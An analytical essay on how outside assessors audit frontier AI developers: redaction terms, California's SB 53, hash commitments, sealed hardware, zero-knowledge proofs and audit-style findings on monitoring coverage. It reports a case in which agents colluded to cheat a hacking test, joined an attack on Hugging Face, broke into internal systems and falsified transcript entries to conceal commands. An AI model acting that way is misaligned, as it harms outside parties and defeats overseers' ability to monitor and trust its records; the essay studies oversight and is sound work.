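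A developer with the power to approve a review may use it lightly. METR's October 2025 review also had to pass a publication review by Anthropic, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. This made it formally closer to the table's first row than to the third, which describes the terms for redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR understood informally that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and a conclusion that the risk was high would have tested this understanding better.

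For their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page internal report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was not meant to provide full public transparency about the monitoring system. These terms were defensible for a first trial of deep access, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything or how serious it was.

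Anthropic and OpenAI sought more control over assessors' reports than their public promises implied. In September 2026, Amodei said that assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have moved on from that demand. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. This lets the developer redact parts of a report if the contract defines confidential information narrowly, but gives it nearly a veto over the whole report if the definition is as broad as the one in OpenAI's excerpts.

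The companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve full texts, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Later that month, METR and Redwood published their pilot summary under terms that did not let them disclose this. Anthropic said that assessors it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new assessors. A trial period makes some sense, but the public also knows least about the independence of new assessors. If the rule covers Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Anthropic could veto reports by an assessor whose parent company, Accenture, also promotes Anthropic's tools.

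Apollo negotiated better terms, at least on paper. It will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, one about training incentives and another about evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversive reasoning. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI may "remove" such information. This difference will matter if Apollo thinks a request is unjustified.

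The ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable may do little by itself. Most unfavourable findings about internal models depend on confidential evidence, so OpenAI will usually have another reason to redact them. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions probably matters more. Apollo could write, for example, that it had found unmonitored agents and that OpenAI had removed the evidence of how many there were.

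Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend in August. Apollo might be able to confirm this from a gap in the logs. If the logs are inconclusive and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

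Requiring some confirmation is sensible, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But interviews are most useful for finding out what nobody wrote down, and Apollo will often have no other evidence on those matters. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, readers will also find it hard to tell whether the engineer is wrong, OpenAI can't find out, or the statement is true and confidential. They would learn much more if OpenAI had to give its reason.

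### How a redaction statement works

In a redaction statement, the assessor tells readers whether the developer removed anything important from the report. The assessor writes the full report, the developer marks what it wants to remove, and the assessor judges whether each cut is important. If none is, the assessor publishes the statement without qualification. Otherwise it qualifies the statement or notes the gap in the text. The report on the Hugging Face break-in opens with such a statement. METR wrote that, except where the text noted otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

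For the October 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to comment on the scope of its redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between commercial interests and transparency, and whether any were material. METR reported that the redactions were relatively small and covered matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters training data. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place, so readers could see which parts of the argument were incomplete. A plain list of redactions is also useful. When asked online about METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included details of a questionnaire and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the report's conclusions or tone.

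Redaction statements can help readers a lot even when they are imperfect, but how much they help depends on how readily assessors judge a cut to be material. As an invented example, suppose that developers cut something material from 20 of every 100 reports. Without redaction statements, any given report has a 20% chance of being one of them. If assessors recognise 15 of the 20 and qualify their statements, 85 reports have a clean statement, and 5 of those (about 6%) have lost something material. If assessors hesitate to judge cuts material and recognise only 5 of the 20, 95 reports have a clean statement, and 15 of those (about 16%) have lost something material.

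Assessors decide for themselves which redactions are material, after seeing all the evidence. An assessor who has already concluded that the monitoring claim is false may consider further details immaterial. Suppose the developer removes the fact that the forty unmonitored agents could have copied the company's most capable model. The claim is false with or without this detail, so removing it does not affect the assessor's conclusion. But a reader who wants to know how worried to be would probably consider it material. METR acknowledged that developers had removed some interesting details supporting the key claims of its Frontier Risk Report, and that it had not qualified its statement in response.

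A clean redaction statement, even if accurate, also doesn't cover what the assessor softened or decided not to write. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

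Assessors could easily improve these statements by saying how the missing evidence would change readers' views. For example, "The removed material would make most readers more concerned" reveals no secrets. Assessors could also test their own judgement of what is material. One small group of experts would read the full report and another would read the version with cuts. All of them would be cleared to see the records, and none would know the assessor's view of the cuts. If those who read the full version were much more worried about the developer's monitoring, the cuts were material, whatever the assessor thought. This test would show the secrets to more people, so it makes sense only for the most important reports.

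### What California law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets developers of the most powerful models redact the documents it requires them to publish. Redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

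The list of grounds is sensible. It doesn't include embarrassment, and the last ground can cover personal data where privacy law protects it. But the clause applies only to documents that developers publish to comply with the act, which don't include an assessor's own report. If its duty to describe redactions covered such reports, it would rule out the terms of METR and Redwood's pilot, under which the two nonprofits could not tell readers whether OpenAI had cut anything. The developer also makes the first decision about which redactions are necessary, and nobody has to state whether a redaction was material.

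The five-year rule makes it riskier for a developer to abuse redactions, because an investigator might later compare the redacted and unredacted versions. But the clause requires the developer to keep only what it removed from a document. If a developer wrote that its monitoring covered all agents and never mentioned the job logs, the clause would not require it to keep those logs. The clause also doesn't require the developer to publish the redacted passages after five years, even if the reason for secrecy no longer applies. Contracts with assessors could fill both gaps by requiring the developer to keep the records behind each finding and to reconsider every redaction on a fixed date.

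### A neutral decision-maker

American judges already settle similar disputes under the Freedom of Information Act. When a government agency refuses to release a document, it has to justify the refusal in court, and the judge can read the document in private before deciding.

Developers and assessors could set up something similar by contract, without a new law. They would jointly appoint a panel of two or three people who understand AI and have no ties to either side. For each disputed passage, the developer would state its ground for secrecy and explain what harm publication would do. The panel could then order the assessor to publish the passage, publish a summary instead, or wait until a set date. The panel would see only the disputed passages and the records needed to judge them, so it would add less risk of a leak than another team of assessors.

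The main danger would be delay, since a developer could dispute fifty passages and hold up an urgent finding for months. To prevent this, a rule could let the assessor publish on time with the disputed passages blacked out and a note that the panel was still considering them. This would be better than letting the assessor publish everything after a deadline, because one slow decision might then permanently expose a real secret.

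The panel might also be too cautious about disclosure. Judges often defer to agencies that warn of a threat to national security, and a panel that hears an AI company warn of catastrophe may do the same. The panel should publish how many redactions it has upheld and on which grounds, so that people can see if it almost never rejects one.

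## Proving facts about records without opening them

A panel that rules on a redaction needs to know that it is reading the same record the assessor read. The developer holds the original and could have edited it in between without the panel noticing. Cryptography can settle this and a few other narrow questions without anyone having to take the developer's word, but it can't show whether the monitoring covers every agent.

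### Fingerprints

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a fingerprint. So a developer can publish the fingerprint of last night's job log and keep the log secret. Anyone who sees the log a year later can hash it again and compare the fingerprints to check whether the log has changed.

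Short records are easy to guess. If a record contains only the name of the engineer who switched off a monitor, an outsider with a staff list could hash each name until one matched the fingerprint. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number, called a salt, before hashing, and reveals the salt only along with the record. The resulting fingerprint is called a commitment. It is described as hiding because outsiders learn nothing about the record from it, and as binding because the developer can't later produce a different record that matches it.

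Commitments take almost no work to make, and they would fix a weakness in California's redaction rule. A developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but an investigator who asks for it in the fifth year must trust the developer's claim that it is the original. If the developer published a salted hash beside each redaction, the investigator could check that the information had not changed since then.

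A commitment shows only that a record hasn't changed since the developer published the fingerprint, not that the record was accurate to begin with. A developer could also prepare two versions of a log, publish their fingerprints in different places and later produce whichever version suits it. A public register that accepts one fingerprint per log per night would prevent this. The developer can still claim to have lost the log or the salt, and readers should be as suspicious of that as of an announced assessment whose results are never published.

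### Hash trees

If the developer publishes only a single hash of the whole log, it has to hand over every entry for someone to check one. A hash tree avoids this. For a log with 1,024 entries, the developer hashes each entry with its own salt, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. The next round leaves 256. After ten rounds, one hash is left, called the root, and the developer publishes it.

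To prove that an entry was in the log, the developer reveals the entry, its salt and ten hashes. The first is the hash of the neighbouring entry, the second is the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree. The checker combines them in order and compares the result with the published root. The ten hashes take 320 bytes and don't reveal any other entry. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs twenty.

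If OpenAI had published a root of its monitor's log every hour in July 2026, it could have shown Hugging Face the entries about the agents that broke in. Hugging Face could have checked that nobody had rewritten those entries since, without seeing the rest of the log. Publishing the root also helps an assessor who samples 300 agents out of 10,000, because the developer can't then alter the sampled entries without detection.

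None of this helps with an agent that nobody logged. A tree with 1,024 entries is no evidence that only 1,024 agents ran.

### Sealed processors

In a model test, the developer usually doesn't want to hand over the model, and the assessor doesn't want the developer to see the questions and train for them. Trusted hardware can keep both the model and the questions secret by running the test in a sealed environment inside a processor. The processor encrypts the environment's memory so that even the machine's owner can't easily read or alter it. At startup, the chip produces an attestation, which is a hash of the loaded software signed with a key that can't be extracted. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a separate server checks the attestation and releases the decryption keys only if the right code is running.

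*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety tests. The assessor loads the encrypted test, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The processor runs the test, signs the score together with fingerprints of the model, test code and questions, and publishes the signed result in a public log. If the developer later serves the model from sealed hardware, users can check that each reply came from the tested model.

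The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had to use general-purpose processors instead of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. This made each token, a word or part of a word, cost 21.7 times as much, and sealing the processor multiplied the cost by another 2.2. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU, so the test didn't quite measure the model that a developer would want to sell. Schnabl and colleagues thought a production version on suitable GPUs might cost only about five times as much as ordinary use.

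*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 research meeting, reports that sealed hardware was generally not yet practical for large-scale use of the most powerful models, which take up several terabytes of memory. Sealed hardware also gives limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. This weakness matters more in an audit than in most uses, because the machine may be on the premises of the company being audited. The assessor could insist on a neutral data centre, but the developer would then worry about the model leaving its premises.

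Everyone also has to trust the hardware's supplier. In the prototype, the supplier was Amazon, an awkward choice for testing Claude because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Repeating the test on hardware from several suppliers would make the result depend less on any one of them, but a flaw in any supplier's hardware could then leak the model.

For the monitoring claim, a sealed processor could load the job logs and the monitor's log, count the agents that appear only in the job logs, and publish the signed count. This would be more useful than running a benchmark, and nobody outside the company would have to see the logs. The count would be correct for the logs provided, but it would miss any agent absent from both.

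### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation correctly while keeping the inputs secret, and it doesn't require trust in a chip. The developer writes the computation as a very large set of equations that hold only if every step is right, and turns these into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a checker can catch a false one by testing a single random point. If the degree is a million and there are 2<sup>124</sup> points to choose from, a false polynomial has at most a 10<sup>6</sup>/2<sup>124</sup> chance of passing, which is less than one in 10<sup>31</sup>. Real systems combine many such checks and mix in random numbers to mask the secret values.

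In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues used such proofs to audit small image classifiers and a film recommender. The developer commits to its training data and its model, proves that it trained one on the other, and then answers an auditor's questions with further proofs. It cost $0.42 to estimate whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film, and $108 to check about a thousand training images for copies of someone's work. An audit that trained the recommender twice, to see how changing its inputs affected its recommendations, cost $8,456. The proofs hide the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) but not its design. They also can't show whether somebody tampered with the training data before the developer committed to it.

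Proofs for very large language models were impractically slow until recently. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, proves an average of about 110 tokens a second on the same model with one GPU, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developer needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running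 the model.

A second system, *Sable* (Solberg 2026), appeared the same month and proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the point where it stops, whereas a provider using FlashProve could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public.

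Both systems prove the output of a special version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds slightly differently depending on the order of the additions, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. A developer therefore can't prove transcripts its ordinary model has already produced. It would have to run its agents on the whole-number version from the start and accept slightly worse results. Sable's version scored 81.8% on a knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than an agent processes in a day.

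Methods that need less computation provide less certainty or less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts the intermediate numbers of a model's calculation into a hash tree and opens a few of them for checking. Committing to a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove it with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024. The checker sees some of the weights each time and could miss a small change in a single reply, but would probably detect repeated cheating. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, but the checker needs a copy of the model. The public therefore can't use it, but an embedded assessor with access to the weights could use it today.

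| System | Largest model tested | Cost | Does the model stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024 | Small image classifiers | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit | Yes, except its design |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times GPU use | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Lightweight proofs, 2026 | 7 billion parameters | Milliseconds per reply | Each check reveals some weights |
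| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times ordinary use | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times ordinary use | Yes, except its design |

Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on a 13-billion-parameter model, whereas leading models are trained on trillions of tokens.

### What still needs a person

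Cryptography comes closest to showing that the tested model is the one in use. The developer could commit to all the model's replies in a hash tree and then prove that a random one in every thousand came from the tested model, which would add roughly 7 to 9% to its computing bill at FlashProve's rates. The sample would almost certainly include at least one reply from a different model if the developer had swapped one in for 5,000 replies, but the chance would be only about 10% if it had done so for 100. If an assessor has an AI model read transcripts on the developer's computers, the same proofs could show that nobody had substituted a weaker model, but not that the model interpreted the transcripts correctly.

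A proof that a model got a certain score on a test can be valid even if the test doesn't measure safety. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can pass a cryptographically proved test and still behave very differently in use, and that auditors therefore need fresh test data the developer hasn't seen. Someone has to write those tests and decide what a score means.

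An assessor also has to find out whether the logs are true and complete. One way is to launch some agents without warning, by every route the assessor can find, and then demand proof that each is in the committed log. If one launch in ten is missing from the log, 30 test agents started by randomly chosen routes have about a 96% chance of revealing the gap. The assessor could also have some of them misbehave, to check whether the monitor read the transcripts that its log marked as read. But the test would miss an engineer's private workaround for launching agents unless someone had told the assessor about it.

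Measuring a data centre's electricity use could provide a second check, since heavy computing that appears in no log would still draw power. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for research that would make their top two assurance levels feasible, and power sensors might help achieve that. But the measurements are coarse, and a few unlogged agents on a busy cluster would probably not show up.

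Experts also need to check the proof software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol is sound, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program all match. Anthropic is also one of the companies outsiders would want to use FlashProve to check. The code is public, so an assessor with the right skills can look for mistakes, and probably should before relying on it.

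## What the public finding says and leaves unestablished

An assessor may have launched test agents, checked the developer's proofs and counted the sessions missing from the monitor's log, but readers know only what the assessor publishes. The fifth premise was that the published finding conveys the result faithfully. A finding can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, but a short finding can be as faithful as a long one if readers can tell what the assessor established and what it didn't.

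### What a finding should contain

Readers who can't see the records will fill any gap in a finding with an assumption, probably a generous one. The table lists what a public finding should contain and, for each item, a mistake that someone reading about the monitoring claim could make if the assessor omitted that item.

| Item | A mistake readers could make without it |
|---|---|
| The claim examined | Thinking that "covers" means staff can stop an agent in time, when it means only that a log exists |
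| Scope | Applying a result about one research team to the whole company |
| Dates | Applying a result from July to agents that staff launch in December |
| Access | Assuming that the assessor saw the job logs, when it saw a presentation about them |
| Methods | Treating sessions that the developer picked as a random sample |
| Conclusion | Guessing the verdict from the tone |
| Assurance level | Not realising how much rests on the developer's word |
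| Exclusions | Assuming that somebody checked whether staff respond to alerts |
| Material redactions | Assuming that nothing important is missing |
| Unanswered questions | Assuming that the assessor found an answer to everything it asked |
| Expiry conditions | Relying on the finding after the developer has replaced its monitor |

An exclusion is something the assessor didn't try to examine, whereas an unanswered question is one it tried to answer and couldn't. Developers will usually prefer exclusions, because "out of scope" sounds more deliberate and less worrying than "we could not determine". If a developer refuses to hand over the job logs and the assessor then describes them as outside its scope, the assessor has misrepresented an unanswered question as an exclusion.

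METR already displays some of these items prominently. Its Frontier Risk Report opens with the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026, so a reader in December can see that the evidence is about nine months old. Expiry conditions are rarer. METR (2026) came close to setting one in March, when it reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later draft, and promised a new review if the published text contained changes that materially affected METR's opinion. That promise covered changes to the document, but not to the model or to how Anthropic's staff used it.

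Careful reporting can't make a vague claim testable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Cotra argued that developers don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a fair objection to auditing a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", on which an assessor can offer only a judgement. It has much less force against the monitoring claim, because somebody can count the agents. An assessor should say whether it is publishing a judgement or a count.

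### Four forms of opinion

Accountants have standard forms of opinion for different audit results. An auditor who is satisfied that a company's accounts are right in all material respects gives an unqualified opinion. Otherwise, the form depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and on how far the problem spreads.

| | The problem is confined to one part | The problem could affect the whole |
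|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a problem, which it must describe. In an adverse opinion, it rejects the accounts as a whole. In a disclaimer, it declines to give an opinion and explains why. If managers withhold evidence after the work has begun, and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, international standards require the auditor to resign if practicable and otherwise to issue a disclaimer.

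An AI assessor could give a qualified opinion on the monitoring claim if one small team's agents ran unmonitored, and an adverse opinion if this happened across the company. If the developer wouldn't release the job logs, the assessor should issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo may need to do so for its question about internal use at OpenAI. A form of disclaimer that everyone recognised would make this easier to admit. Without one, an assessor may be tempted to publish something vague, since a report without a conclusion looks like wasted work.

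Standard forms can also make every report sound alike. Auditors' reports on company accounts were almost identical for decades, and most readers checked only whether the opinion was clean. Since 2016, international standards have also required auditors of listed companies to describe "key audit matters", the issues that took most of their attention. AI assessors could likewise name the questions they found hardest.

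### What 400 clean sessions can establish

Suppose a developer's staff started 10,000 agent sessions in September. The computing cluster's job log lists all of them, but the monitor has logs for only 9,200. The assessor draws 400 of the 9,200 at random, and two people read each log to check for anything that should have raised an alert but didn't. They find no such cases.

The assessor read 400 randomly chosen sessions and found no failure. "We found no failure" would also be true if the assessor had read only four sessions, or 400 that the developer had picked. Because the sample is random and has 400 sessions, the assessor can also say that failures are rare among logged sessions. If the monitor had missed something in a share *p* of them, the chance of drawing 400 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)<sup>400</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so the assessor can say with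 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.75%. (For a sample with no failures, dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.) At that rate, the monitor would still have missed something in about 69 of the 9,200 sessions.

None of this applies to the 800 sessions (8%) that were never in the monitor's log, because they could not have been sampled. If a server crash lost them at random, they probably resemble the others. If engineers started them through a workaround, they may be the ones that most needed watching. Counting all 800 as failures would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from 0.75% to about 8.7%. The assessor can only report that it could not tell whether these sessions were failures.

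The 0.75% figure also does not measure how well the monitor detects misbehaviour. Suppose only four of the 400 sessions should have raised an alert, and the monitor caught all four. A monitor that missed half of all misbehaviour would still catch all four one time in 16. Missed alerts may be rare mainly because the agents rarely misbehaved that month, and the monitor might miss many cases in a month when they misbehaved often.

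The calculation also assumes that the people reading the sessions would notice every missed alert. If they noticed only 60%, the limit for logged sessions would rise from 0.75% to about 1.2%.

### Three ways to report it

A developer's press office could turn this record into a misleading finding without inventing anything:

> An independent assessor read a random sample of 400 agent sessions and found no missed alerts. We can say with 95% confidence that our monitoring is more than 99% reliable.

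The first sentence is true, but the second applies a figure about logged sessions to the monitor, and most readers would conclude that the monitoring claim holds. Accounting firms often require clients to get permission before quoting from a report, and AI assessors should probably do the same.

An assessor who wanted to avoid offending anyone might publish an empty finding:

> We reviewed how the developer monitors its internal agents and found several strengths and some areas for improvement. The monitoring is broadly consistent with emerging good practice.

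No fact about the logs could prove this wrong, and an assessor could write it without opening one. A sound finding would be longer:

> We examined the claim that the developer's monitoring covered every agent session its staff started in September 2026. The claim is false. The computing cluster's job log lists 10,000 sessions, and the monitor has no log of 800 of them. We don't know what those agents did. We read 400 of the other 9,200 sessions, chosen at random, and found no missed alerts. The monitor probably missed something in fewer than 0.75% of logged sessions (95% confidence, assuming we would have noticed any missed alerts). Only four of the 400 contained anything that should have raised an alert, so we can't say how good the monitor is at catching misbehaviour. We had full access to both logs and interviewed six engineers. We relied on the developer for the completeness of the job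 log, which puts this finding at AAL-2. We did not examine how staff respond to alerts. The developer removed the name of the tool that started most of the unlogged sessions, which does not affect our conclusions. This finding lapses on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the developer changes how staff launch agents.

The verdict comes near the top of the finding because a newspaper would probably quote only one sentence. The developer might argue instead for a qualified opinion that monitoring covered all agents except in 800 sessions. That would be fair if the assessor knew that those sessions were harmless experiments by one team. But the assessor doesn't know what they were, so it has no basis for treating the problem as confined, and the claim said "every".

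### A full report for some readers and a short one for everyone

Some readers need more detail than an assessor can safely publish. Companies that store other firms' data have the same problem, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants lets an auditor write two reports on the same work. The SOC 2 report describes the company's systems and lists the auditor's tests of its security controls, with the result of each test. It is restricted to customers and others who know enough to interpret it, and they usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The SOC 3 report is for the general public. It includes the auditor's opinion and a short description of the system, but not the tests or their results.

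An AI assessor could give its full report to regulators, insurers and large customers, who could object if the public version misrepresented it. But anyone who reads only a SOC 3 report, the public version of a company's audit, can't see how many tests the company failed. An auditor can still give a clean opinion after some failures, for example if another control made up for them, and only the restricted report lists those failures. The public version of an AI assessment should include at least the number of failed tests and what each was meant to check.

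The public report should also show where it differs from the confidential one. METR and Redwood's private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and put each paraphrase in curly brackets. On one chart, METR warned that it might have rounded some figures in a way it deliberately did not describe. Readers can't recover the original figures, but they know not to rely on the exact numbers.

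### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another used a shared message board to help each other cheat on a test of hacking skills, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR said that summer a full investigation of such behaviour could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. METR also thought narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and on 29 July it agreed to carry one out with Redwood.

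The three investigators made three two-day visits. On the first two, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had shut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

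To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that because of gaps within transcripts, it had only a bit over 90% of the activity. METR could estimate what was missing because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. The assessor with 800 unlogged sessions would need a similar second record to find out what those agents had done.

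OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. It told METR that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, but METR could not confirm this. The end date is easier to defend because METR's transcripts also indicated that the agents had lost access to Hugging Face by then. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

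The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI added the last one. METR's earlier list had also included three questions that were out of scope under the agreement: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack were also out of scope.

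The report contains several different kinds of result, and a reader who runs them together will come away with the wrong idea.

| What METR did | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured | The agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages |
| Searched and found none | Transcripts that agents had falsified extensively or subtly |
| Could not tell | Why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July |
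| Did not examine | How training produced the behaviour |

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had deliberately altered entries to show a different command from the one they had run. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique. But the search had missed some known cases, so METR expected the true share to be somewhat higher, and it could not rule out subtler alterations. Publishing a fingerprint of each transcript would not have prevented this, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. A fingerprint would have helped with the message board, because agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so to any important extent.

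The investigators also depended on a model that had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, did most of their reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

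OpenAI then commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone. The two sides published on the same day in August. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside analysis was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had helped validate its key findings, and that the work with METR and Redwood had informed its analysis. METR and Redwood stated that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their scope. METR therefore did not confirm OpenAI's account, though a hurried reader could easily conclude that it had.

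Critics asked why OpenAI had left out the weeks when its agents took control of parts of the company's own systems. They also rejected the word "independent", because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, could remove any non-public information and would decide whether to invite the same people again. One critic thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they realised the agents' collaboration had begun before the period they were studying.

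The investigators had anticipated some of this. They had admitted that their concern about discouraging future invitations affected the drafting, but they stood by their answers to the seven questions. They pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited them back and given them much broader data than at first. They defended their reliance on AI by saying people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

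The critics are right that the scope was too narrow for an incident this serious. But METR described that scope in detail, and although a narrow scope limits what readers can conclude from the report, it isn't a reason to disbelieve the report's own conclusions, most of which were embarrassing for OpenAI. If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only the company's account. The influence on emphasis and tone is harder to dismiss, because readers can't compare the drafts. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but very little evidence of why they did it or whether they would do it again.

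### When the assessor agrees for a different reason

An assessor can also accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that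 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

None of the accountants' four forms of opinion fits this result. An auditor's opinion concerns whether the accounts are right, and the quality of the finance director's reasoning is secondary. Here the reasoning mattered more than the conclusion. The headline "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate, but anyone who read only that would wrongly think that Anthropic had made its case.

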